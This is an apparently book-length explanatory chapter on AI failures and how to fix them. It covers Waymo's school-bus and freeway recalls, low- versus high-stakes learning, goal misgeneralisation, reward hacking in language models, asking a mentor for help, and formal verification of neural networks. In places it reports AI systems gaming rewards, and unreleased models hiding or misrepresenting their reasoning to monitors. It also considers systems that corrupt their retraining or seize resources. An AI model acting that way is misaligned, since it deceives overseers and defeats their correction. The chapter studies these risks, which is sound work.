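Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals, and to stay stopped. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained why its cars sometimes drove on. The software had long included a feature that keeps a car from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. A release dated 20 August 2025, in wide use from mid-September, changed a different part of the system, which predicts what other road users intend to do. That change caused a negative flip, in which a car waiting for a school bus sometimes classified itself as blocking the bus and moved off.

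Waymo found the first known case, from 22 September, through its own monitoring. Its engineers traced the cause in October, began installing a fix on 5 November and had updated every affected car by 17 November. NHTSA had meanwhile opened an investigation, after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car going around a stopped bus while children were getting off. When Waymo filed the recall in December, it knew of 12 traffic citations related to the defect and no collisions.

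Austin's school district counted violations itself, using cameras on its buses, and had recorded 19 by early December. According to School Bus Fleet, the district said that five of them came after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo had reassured it that updates were in place. Installation took another 12 days, so some of the cars involved may not have had the fix yet. But the total had reached 24 by the middle of January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. That means 14 violations came before the letter and ten in the ten weeks after it, a period that included the winter holidays.

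Pickford, a school police official, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that "the Waymos were not learning," whereas human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket. Pickford also said that Waymo refused to pause its service during pick-up and drop-off hours. In December, Waymo collected data on the district's buses, apparently to improve how its cars recognise the signals. If so, Waymo suspected that the cars had trouble recognising the signals, in addition to mistakenly trying to avoid blocking the bus.

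An incident on 12 January 2026 had a different immediate cause, a remote worker's wrong answer. The National Transportation Safety Board gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. The car then sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

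The car did well by the standards of the section on detection, since it stopped and referred a doubtful case to a person. The fallback failed because the person gave the wrong answer. The November fix stopped cars from prioritizing not blocking a bus over waiting for it, which would not help a car that had received a wrong answer. In both incidents a Waymo passed a stopped school bus, but the two failures need different repairs. The Go programs had a similar problem with different kinds of ring.

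### What "most incidents came after the fix" means

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, numbered RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo cars. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the regulator had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete. The query will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It can lead to a demand for another recall, but it is not a finding that the remedy failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it has made "significant improvements" and has received no citations since March.

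NHTSA and Waymo could both be right. The November fix may have left many failures unfixed, and later changes may have removed most of them by the spring. However, a car gets a citation only if somebody records the violation and acts on it. The first known case of the defect, in September 2025, led to no citation, and Waymo found it only through its own monitoring. Eight months without citations is encouraging but does not prove that the cars have stopped passing buses.

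The regulator's statement is also weaker than it sounds, because the period after the fix was much longer than the period before it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete. Suppose it caused 12 incidents in those weeks, and 20 more occurred in the next 36 weeks of school. Then 20 of the 32 incidents, or 62%, came after the fix, although the weekly rate fell from 1.33 to 0.56. If the cars also met twice as many buses per week as before, the rate per encounter fell by 79%. If instead the fix had done nothing and the cars met buses as often as before, 48 of 60 incidents would have come after it, which is also a majority.

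Telling these cases apart requires the number of encounters. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). But in its summary of the new query, the regulator marked even the total number of incidents as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny. Education Week (2026) reports that Waymo's safety chief has spoken of thousands of school bus encounters a week. If there are 2,000, one violation a week is a failure rate of 0.05%.

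A classifier with that error rate would be excellent in the sense of being usually right. The district wanted something closer to the strict sense, in which a car never breaks the rule. One violation it recorded, in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, shows why. Waymo has defended its cars by comparing them with human drivers, and the five other vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January suggest that human drivers do not set a high standard here. But a car could beat that standard both before and after an update, so the comparison would not show whether the update worked.

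### Closed freeway lanes

The freeway failures are harder to attribute to a longer period of observation. Waymo began offering public rides on freeways in November 2025. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved its cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

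According to Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo took the cars off freeways again while it worked on a remedy. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards, and slowed the car whenever it might be in one. Waymo also began identifying planned closures in advance and let remote workers do more if a car got into a construction zone anyway. It began resuming freeway driving on 25 June.

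Eight more cars entered closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to NHTSA's notice of the next recall (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). On 6 November Waymo updated the software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three cars drove into lanes that workers had marked off with cones at a construction site on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day a Waymo car tried to overtake highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic, and it briefly drove onto the shoulder.

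California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, effective 11 November. The department told KQED that "recurring incursions" into active construction zones posed an imminent hazard and had continued after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May incidents. Waymo replied that the incidents on Route 101 had involved no collisions or injuries (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo also stopped freeway driving in the rest of the country and, on 19 November, filed the new recall without a finished remedy. California will lift its restriction when Waymo shows that its corrective action works.

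Waymo had tried to fix this failure three times in about seven months, with operational changes in the spring, new software in June and another update in November. Cars entered closed lanes after each attempt. The rate may still have fallen, but these reports cannot show whether it did, because they do not give the miles driven on freeways or the number of closures the cars handled correctly. Some of the autumn incidents may have involved cars that the June recall did not cover, because the recall applied only to Waymo's fifth-generation system and the autumn incidents involved both the fifth and sixth generations. Still, three cars entering one closure within days of an update is strong evidence that the update did not solve the problem.

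The incidents were also clustered, with 15 of the 24 cars in these counts failing on just three dates (19 April, 18 May and 9 November). When many cars run the same software, a set of cones that misleads one is likely to mislead the next, whereas human drivers differ in what confuses them. If five cars fail at similar closures on one day, those failures are not independent, so the 24 incidents provide much less information about how often closures mislead the software than 24 independent failures would. An advantage of shared software is that a fix that works can reach every car in a fortnight.

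### Floodwater and police officers

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), it detected water that might be impassable, slowed down but kept driving. The error was in how the car responded to the water, so a better detector would not have helped.

The same day, Waymo restricted when and where its cars could drive, using weather controls and map changes to keep them off faster roads that were likely to flood. This protects passengers much sooner than new software could, but it doesn't fix how the cars respond to floodwater. When Waymo filed the recall in May, it was still developing a permanent remedy, and NHTSA told it to submit an amended report describing that remedy.

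The hand-signal recall followed a collision at an intersection, where a Waymo car was following an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo completed the update on 6 November, 13 days before it filed the recall. Waymo had also completed the school bus fix before filing that recall, but the violations in Austin continued. The cars have been driving with the hand-signal update for only a month, so it is too early to tell whether it will work better.

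In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, Hogan lists related cases a car might meet. Someone who is not a police officer might wave it through a red light, or an officer might direct it onto a freeway where it is not allowed to drive. Hogan thinks there are "a million more what-ifs" of this kind and expects the company to solve them with a new recall as each comes up. That can work if a few kinds of case cause most failures, but not if there are a million equally rare kinds.

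### Was it the neural network?

None of the five situations was unforeseen in the sense used here. Learner drivers hear about school buses, road works, floods and police officers directing traffic. Waymo had designed a feature with school buses in mind, and the Phoenix closures were planned in advance. Its record therefore shows how well developers repaired failures in kinds of situations they knew they had to handle. Repairing failures nobody has thought of ought to be harder, but the record contains no direct test of this. The record also doesn't show whether the inputs were unfamiliar to the networks, since Waymo's training data may have included thousands of stopped buses and lines of cones.

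Some of the failures may not have been in a neural network. Waymo's recall reports don't identify which parts of its software were written by hand and which were learned from examples. The section for the cause of the defect is blank in the school bus, flood and construction reports, although Waymo describes some of the mechanism elsewhere in them. Neural networks are commonly used to predict what other road users will do, but the ranking of one hazard above another could be either learned or set by a rule that an engineer wrote. A remedy that changes the ranking could therefore involve retraining a network or editing code.

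For this reason, the recalls are better evidence about repairing a complete driving system than about retraining a network. The regulator is better placed to tell the two apart, because in 2025 it asked Waymo to explain the software's decisions in each school bus incident and to describe every relevant design change since March 2020.

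## What if one failure is too costly to learn from?

When Waymo filed its school bus recall, it knew of no collisions caused by the defect, so it could study each violation and try again. Engineers can't work this way if the first failure does irreparable harm. Learning theory can guarantee a limit on how many mistakes a program makes while it learns, even if the source of its inputs keeps changing, but the limit doesn't account for how bad each mistake is.

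### A limit on the number of mistakes

Suppose a program labels pictures "cat" or "dog" one at a time, and someone tells it the right answer after each one. It starts with a list of candidate rules. For each picture it gives the answer that most rules on the list give, and then it deletes every rule that was wrong. This is the halving algorithm. Whenever the program makes a mistake, at least half the rules on the list were wrong too, so the list shrinks by at least half. If it starts with N rules, at most N/2ᴹ remain after M mistakes. If one of the rules is always right, the program never deletes it, so at least one rule remains:

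1 ≤ N/2ᴹ, and therefore M ≤ log₂ N

For a million rules, log₂ N is 19.93, so the program makes at most 19 mistakes, however many pictures it sees and whoever chooses them. The test-set bound required every picture to come from the same source, but online learning, in which examples arrive one by one, needs no assumption about where they come from (Kakade, *Mistake Bound Model, Halving Algorithm, Linear Classifiers, & Perceptron*).

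The halving bound assumes that one rule on the list never errs. *Binomial Weighting* points out that engineers can't generally expect this. A longer list is more likely to include a perfect rule, but it also raises the limit on mistakes. A network with a million 16-bit weights has 2 to the power of 16 million possible settings. If the list included them all, the limit would be 16 million mistakes, and no computer could store the list.

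For some infinite lists of rules, there is no limit on the number of mistakes. Suppose each rule answers "dog" below some point on a line and "cat" above it. An opponent can always ask about a point between the highest known "dog" and the lowest known "cat", and whichever answer the program gives, some rule on the list makes it wrong. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice* (2023) describes the Littlestone dimension, a measure of a list's difficulty. It equals the best achievable limit when one rule is always right, and it is infinite for this list.

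Even with a limit of 19 mistakes, we don't know when they will happen or how much harm they will do. The last one could come after a billion correct answers. If each mistake costs $100, the total is at most $1,900. But if any one of them could cause a nuclear accident, a limit of 19 doesn't make the network safe to use.

### Low stakes and high stakes

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a setting low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. Only average behaviour matters, over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. Engineers then don't have to anticipate unfamiliar inputs. When the inputs change, the system does badly for a while, but engineers retrain it on the new inputs and the total damage stays small.

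Christiano's formal version compares a system with one that always does what its developers intend. If one decision can lose at most ρ, retraining takes k decisions to catch up, and the system makes T decisions, the total shortfall should be at most about ρk√T. With a maximum loss of $10 per decision, a delay of ten decisions and a million decisions in all, the limit is $100,000, or ten cents per decision. Over four million decisions, the average falls to five cents. But if one decision could lose a billion dollars, the limit over a million decisions would be ten trillion dollars, which is too high to offer any protection.

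Mathematicians can prove bounds like this when the error, as a function of the weights, is shaped like a bowl. For neural networks it isn't, and Christiano relies on a less formal argument that retraining should still work about as well. A low-stakes setting can also go badly wrong if the system does harm in thousands of small steps that people don't understand. And it stops being low-stakes if the system can quickly corrupt its own retraining or seize resources from the people who would correct it, so the stakes depend on the system's abilities as well as the task.

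### Does good behaviour in safe conditions carry over?

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that developers of very capable AI cannot avoid a high-stakes setting. His list of reasons, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), centres on the "first critical try", the first time people operate a system that would kill everyone if it had the wrong aims, leaving nobody to retrain it.

Developers have to train such a system while it is too weak or too confined to do much damage, because they can't let it attempt catastrophes and mark them as wrong. They then rely on its good behaviour carrying over to conditions in which it could do serious damage. That change in conditions is a distribution shift for which they can't safely collect labelled failures. The toy classifier needed one labelled cartoon, but the equivalent example here would be an actual disaster.

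Yudkowsky expects the shift to be large, because a more capable system has options that a weaker one lacks. For example, a system needs a good deal of capability to deceive its developers by behaving well during training. Developers could try to provoke such problems in weaker systems first, but they would have to predict which ones were coming, and their remedies would have to work on the stronger system too. Yudkowsky thinks people would eventually solve these problems if they had unlimited retries.

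In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic, responds to a book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares develop the argument. He objects that much of the argument amounts to the general point that many functions fit the same training data. That is true of every neural network, yet networks often do well on unfamiliar inputs. Picking the action that complies with an instruction may not be very different from picking the picture that contains a cat, which image classifiers do well enough for practical use even though attackers can provoke strange errors. A system with strange motives also only has to avoid catastrophic actions on the dangerous inputs it actually receives, rather than behave well on every conceivable input. Developers can keep those dangerous inputs few by limiting what the system can do.

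The evidence from image classifiers is less comforting than Carlsmith suggests. CLIP models that had never trained on drawings did much worse on them than models that had, and the accuracy of tumour classifiers at a new hospital was hard to predict. Carlsmith accepts that the standard must be "radically higher" for AI that might destroy the world. Suppose a system refuses a catastrophic action 99.9% of the time and has 1,000 independent opportunities to take one. The probability that it refuses every time is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. For that probability to reach 99.9%, the system could fail only about once in a million opportunities.

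Carlsmith expects that if a few copies of a system went wrong, people could use the others to help deal with the faulty ones. This would make some high-stakes failures recoverable, but only if the copies fail separately. Waymo's cars, which all ran similar software, tended to fail on the same days.

### Running past the coin

A system can also stay competent in a new setting while doing the wrong thing there. Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), using reinforcement learning, which makes a network more likely to repeat actions that earned a reward. Their network played CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the character still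 got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, as opposed to a failure of capability, such as getting stuck or running into an enemy. "Goal" here means what the behaviour achieves, whether or not the network wants anything. Going right and reaching the coin had earned the same reward on every training level, so training couldn't favour one over the other, just as the owners' photographs couldn't determine the toy classifier's weights. In another experiment, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze, and nothing in its training determined whether colour or shape mattered. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

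Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level. But the researchers knew which feature to vary because they had set up the ambiguity. Langosco and colleagues also explain why this kind of failure is worse than incompetence when the stakes are high. An agent that gets stuck can cause accidents, but one that keeps its skills can use them to bring about an outcome nobody wanted.

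### The same failure in language models

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) built a version of CoinRun for language models. They turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and rewarded models for correct answers, but the correct answer was always option A. They then tested the models on new questions with the answers shuffled. One small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, chose A 99% of the time and got 26% right, about the same as guessing. The same model got 67% right after training on shuffled answers.

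Some models could still do the mathematics. Another language model judged that, on 66% of the questions, Qwen2.5-3B reached the correct answer in its reasoning but then chose the wrong option. The figure was 19% under a stricter check that looked only at the last number in the reasoning. Larger Qwen models mostly avoided the shortcut, but the accuracy of Llama 3.1-8B, the largest Llama model tested, fell from 82% to 31%, so size alone doesn't predict which models are vulnerable.

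The habit also spread to other subjects. On 50 questions about biology, logic and other topics, the share of questions on which Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A rose from 27% to 77%. Mishra and colleagues then retrained the models on shuffled mathematics questions. Several recovered on mathematics, but two of the three copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A on about 84% of the other questions. Fifty questions are too few for precise estimates, though a change this large is unlikely to be chance.

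*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) goes further by building models designed to generalise badly. The researchers trained a small model to imitate two characters, each about half the time. Alice answers questions marked "Distribution: A" and refuses those marked "Distribution: B", and Bob does the opposite. They then rewarded the model for correct answers to questions marked A. Its accuracy on those rose from 40% to 63%, but its accuracy on the same questions marked B fell from 40% to zero, because the training had selected Alice.

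In a second experiment, the marks were years. Training on questions from 2025 improved the model's answers for 2025 but not for 2026 or 2027, and further training on 2026 didn't improve them for 2027. In a low-stakes setting that could be good enough, since engineers could retrain the model each year to fix the previous year's failures. It wouldn't be enough if a single year of failures could do unacceptable harm. Barzdukas and colleagues present these models as proof that such failures are possible and don't expect natural failures to look much like these.

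### Asking for help first

If a single mistake could be catastrophic, a system might learn from someone who already knows what to do instead of by trial and error. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied a program that receives one input at a time and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it the right action. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the program's chance of survival is the product of these probabilities. The aim is to survive almost as often as the mentor would, while asking about a shrinking share of inputs.

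In general this is impossible. The proof divides the possible inputs into many small sections, each with its own safe action, so that advice about one section doesn't help in any other. Suppose there are 10,000 sections with a million inputs spread evenly over them, and the program asks a mentor 1,000 questions. It gets no advice on at least 9,000 sections and guesses wrong in about half of them, which affects about 450,000 inputs. If each wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, the program's chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 77,000, whereas a mentor who knew the safe action in every section would certainly survive.

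The positive result needs two further assumptions. One is that the mentor follows some rule from a known collection that is learnable in the ordinary online sense, for example because its Littlestone dimension is finite. The other, local generalisation, is that advice for one input is nearly as safe for a similar one. If m(x) is the mentor's action for input x, and μ(x, a) is the probability that action a avoids catastrophe there, then for any two inputs x and x′

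|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

With L = 0.1 and a distance of 0.01, borrowing the advice adds at most 0.001 to the risk.

The program keeps a weight for each rule and lowers it when the rule disagrees with the mentor, whereas halving would discard the rule. It sometimes asks for help at random, and it always asks when the input is too far from every earlier case in which the mentor took the action the program is about to take. The weights limit the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits the harm of each one, which halving alone could not do. Plaut and colleagues prove that, as the number of inputs grows, both the extra risk of catastrophe and the share of inputs on which the program asks for help approach zero.

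The extra risk and the share of inputs the program asks about may approach zero very slowly. For T inputs, each described by n measurements, the bound on the extra risk shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the bound on the number of questions grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms. For a million inputs with one measurement each, the bounds are 0.01 and 100,000 questions. With ten measurements they are 0.52 and about 720,000, so the program might ask about most inputs and still run a serious risk. A photograph has thousands of measurements. A network's features are fewer, but they did not reliably separate dogs from cats.

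Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended the result to programs that must also do something useful and whose actions have permanent effects. In their example, one untried action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and no program can tell which is which without help. They prove that, under similar assumptions, a program with a mentor can come to do about as well on average as the mentor while asking for help less and less often.

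Asking for help worked less well in practice. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent call on an expert agent whenever it was unsure which action to take. This helped the agent reach more coins, but it mostly asked after it had run past the coin and hit the wall at the end. Asking at random moments worked better, because some of the advice came early enough. Asking when a detector flagged a scene as unusual did only about as well as asking at random.

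The researchers got much better timing when they trained a separate network on levels with misplaced coins to decide when to ask. It asked on 11.4% of the steps when the coin was in view and never when it wasn't, but a real system would not have those levels to train on. Trinh and colleagues suspect that the original agent's features did not represent the coin, because the agent had never needed to detect it. In CoinRun, asking late loses a few points, but in a high-stakes setting the catastrophe would already have happened. The theorem also guarantees only that the program will be almost as safe as its mentor, and a mentor can be wrong, like the remote worker who gave a Waymo car the wrong answer about a school bus.

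### The dispute over unreleased models

AI companies now have to decide whether their strongest models are too risky to release and learn from. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August 2026 because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic was heavily using an unreleased "Model 2" for coding, agent work and generating data, and had no plans to release it. Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory models that it doesn't intend to release, so the decision may not have been a safety measure.

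By November the disagreement had reached the companies' own staff. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. They said that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, that these models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed they could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, others wanted the companies to stop training new models, and several feared that executives would put profit first.

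The sources also said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote misleading accounts of it for the people monitoring them. If so, these models violate the assumption in Carlsmith's argument that a system is not distorting the evidence about how it will behave. But the sources are anonymous, and Mills gives no test results showing how often this happens or how serious it is.

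OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It had already delayed the start of training for one recent model to improve security. Mills attributes a hack of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to unreleased models, which supports Anthropic's point about internal models.

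Keeping a model inside the company reduces the number of people who can misuse it and the variety of inputs it receives. But a model that writes its developer's code and generates data may also influence how the developer trains and checks later models. An undetected failure in that work could damage the retraining that is supposed to correct failures. Christiano's low-stakes setting rules out such damage.

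## What can a mathematical proof about a network establish?

A mathematical proof can establish that a network's output satisfies a condition for every input in a region, even if the region contains infinitely many untested inputs and an attacker chooses among them. This is useful where one failure would do irreparable harm, and engineers want to know how the network behaves before they use it. Engineers first write a specification, which states the region and the condition. Formal verification means proving by computation that the network meets the specification. A successful proof gives a certificate that covers only that region and that condition.

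### A network small enough to prove by hand

Many networks consist largely of rectified linear units, or ReLUs, the on-or-off units that made networks hard to repair. A ReLU computes max(0, z), so it is on when z is positive. Here is a network with one input and three ReLUs:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(−x − 1)

Suppose y must be at most 0.6 whenever x is between 0 and 1. The simplest method works out the range of each term separately. The first term lies between 0 and 1, and the second between 0 and 0.5. The third is always 0, because −x − 1 is negative for every x between 0 and 1. These ranges give an upper bound on y of 1 − 0 + 0 = 1.

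This bound is correct but too loose to prove the condition. It combines a first term of 1 with a second term of 0, but the first term is 1 only at x = 1, where the second is 0.5. Splitting the region at x = 0.5 gives a tight enough bound. To the left of the split, the second unit is off and y = x, which is at most 0.5. To the right, it is on and y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. The network is linear on each piece and the two pieces cover the region, so y never exceeds 0.5 there.

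At x = −3, however, the first two units are off, the third outputs 2, and y = 2. This doesn't contradict the proof, because −3 is outside the region it covers. No test between 0 and 1 would have revealed this output, because the third unit is off throughout that range.

### Bounds first, then splits

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call a verification program sound if everything it reports as proved is true, and complete if it can prove every true property. The range method is sound, but it is incomplete because it could not prove the true property that y stays below 0.6.

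Better programs use lines instead of fixed ranges, a method known as linear bound propagation. ReLU(z) is always at least 0 and at least z. If a program uses the first bound for ReLU(x − 0.5), it gets y ≤ x, which again allows y to reach 1. If it uses the second, it gets y ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5, which finishes the proof without any split. Any line az with a between 0 and 1 is also a valid lower bound, and a = ½ would give y ≤ 0.75. The leading programs search for the slopes that give the tightest final bound.

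They also need an upper bound for each unit. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the straight line joining the two ends of the graph works:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

For z between −1 and 1, this allows an output of up to 0.5 at z = 0, where the true output is 0. In a network with many layers, such gaps add up, and the program may fail to rule out a violation that never happens.

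The program then splits the problem, either by dividing the input region or by treating a unit's "on" and "off" cases separately, and calculates new bounds for each part. This method is called branch and bound. Smaller parts leave fewer units undecided, and a unit known to be on or off needs no approximation. The program continues until it has proved that the condition holds in every part, found an input that breaks it, or run out of time.

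### Why an exact answer can take so long

If n units are undecided, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off. Each combination is a linear problem that a computer can solve efficiently, but 300 undecided units can have about 10⁹⁰ combinations. Katz, Barrett and colleagues argued in *Reluplex* (2017) that deciding whether any input breaks a specification is NP-complete. Every known exact method for NP-complete problems can take exponential time in the worst case.

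Their argument turns logic puzzles into networks. In these puzzles, someone has to make each variable true or false so that every clause, such as "A or B or not C", has at least one true part. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, so that "not C" becomes 1 − C. If the three parts of a clause have the values a, b and c, a network can compute

1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + c))

For each clause in the puzzle, the network computes a value that is 1 if at least one of the clause's three parts is true and 0 if all three are false. These values add up to the number of clauses only when the puzzle is solved. A program that could always decide quickly whether a network's output can reach a given number could therefore solve all these puzzles quickly.

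The difficulty is that a network's inputs need not be 0 or 1. Setting every variable to 0.5 would satisfy every clause without solving the puzzle. Katz and colleagues added units to reject such values, but Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found that these units let every value between 0 and 1 through. They repaired the proof with the expression

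ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½

which equals 0 only if x is 0 or 1. They also showed that the problem remains just as hard for networks with a single layer. But this is a result about the worst case, and the networks that engineers want to verify may be much easier.

### Proofs for a collision-avoidance system

Katz and colleagues tested their program, Reluplex, on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid other aircraft. The prototype used 45 networks, which together took up less than 3 megabytes and replaced a table of more than 2 gigabytes. Each network had 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scored five possible instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right. The collision-avoidance network that Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired belongs to the same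 family.

The researchers checked ten properties. For example, the score for "clear of conflict" should always stay on the favourable side of a threshold when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this for 41 of the 45 networks and ran out of time on the other four. The work took about four and a half days of computing and 1.5 million splits, far fewer than 10⁹⁰, because deciding about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle all the others. Reluplex also proved that 42 networks never give "clear of conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead.

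Some of the properties were false. In one case, Reluplex found an input for which a network's advice disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. In another case, 35 networks broke a rule about distant aircraft, but the rule was stricter than what people wanted from the system. The networks were designed to favour repeating their previous advice, so the researchers decided that the behaviour was acceptable.

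Earlier collision-avoidance software was tested in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but those tests cannot rule out a fault between the simulated points. Because the network has only five inputs, a proof can cover a whole range of speeds, distances and angles. The proof does not establish that aircraft following the network's advice will stay apart, because that also depends on how they move. Katz and colleagues left that question to later work, and a regulator deciding whether to approve the system would also need it answered.

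### What verification programs could prove in 2026

Verification has become much faster since Reluplex. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the results of 13 programs. Three solved all 186 tasks about the ACAS Xu networks within the limit of 116 seconds per task, proving the property in 139 and finding a counterexample in the other 47.

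The main track had 3,373 tasks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound. It solved 3,164 tasks (93.8%), 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 92.1%. PyRAT came third with 79.4%. A simple baseline program solved 46%.

The winner's results on some of the benchmarks show how much the difficulty varies:

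| Benchmark | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| VGG-16, changed pixels | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Slanted digits | 342,000 to 855,000 | 64 | 8 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

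The overall figure of 93.8% applies to the benchmark tasks and may not hold for other networks engineers might care about, because participants chose the benchmarks by vote and almost a third of the tasks involve very small sentence classifiers. Each task also had a time limit, so an unsolved task might only need more time.

VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, was the largest network in the competition. Its 18 tasks allowed changes to between one and all 150,528 of the numbers that make up a picture, and all 18 were proved. For vision transformers nearly two thousand times smaller, 77 of the 200 tasks were not proved. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. If the specification lets only a few pixels change, most units in a network of any size probably stay either on or off for every allowed input.

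The regions in image benchmarks are usually tiny. One set of tasks covers classifiers that recognise objects in a room as the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. Allowing larger changes lowers accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report the certified accuracy of classifiers trained to be easy to certify. This is the share of test pictures for which the network gives the right label and a program proves that no permitted change alters it. When each colour value could change by 2 steps out of 255, one network had an ordinary accuracy of 83.5% and a certified accuracy of 66.0%. A network of the same design, trained for changes of 8 steps, scored 57.2% and 35.5%.

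Each of these proofs covers one picture and slightly altered versions of it, so a new photograph needs a new proof. When the network is in use, nobody has labelled the new photograph correctly in advance, so the proof can show only that small changes don't affect the network's answer. If the cat-and-dog classifier labels a picture of an aeroplane "cat", a program might well prove that it also labels every slightly altered version of that picture "cat". This kind of robustness protects against some attacks but does not make the network right about unfamiliar inputs.

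Proofs about controllers can cover much more. One benchmark in the competition tests whether a network would keep a simulated drone stable from every starting state in a six-dimensional region. The winner settled all 80 tasks, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. However, these tasks use a second network to approximate the drone's physics, so the proofs are about that approximation.

A benchmark called "real-world distribution shifts" makes a similar substitution. It tests whether classifiers of handwritten digits can be certified against shear, a distortion that slants the digit. The set of all slanted 7s is hard to describe as a range of pixel values, so the benchmark uses a generative network trained to produce distorted digits from an ordinary digit and a few numbers describing the distortion. The classifier is attached to this generator, and verifiers check the combination. The winning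 verifier proved that the classifier gave the right label in 64 of 72 tasks and found counterexamples in the other eight.

These proofs cover far more varied pictures than a fixed change per pixel would allow. But each proof covers only the pictures that the generator produces for one kind of distortion near one original digit. If the generator never produces a 7 slanted the way some people write it, the proof does not cover their 7s. There is a separate dispute about whether anyone can describe everything a network will meet in the world.

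### Certificates from random noise

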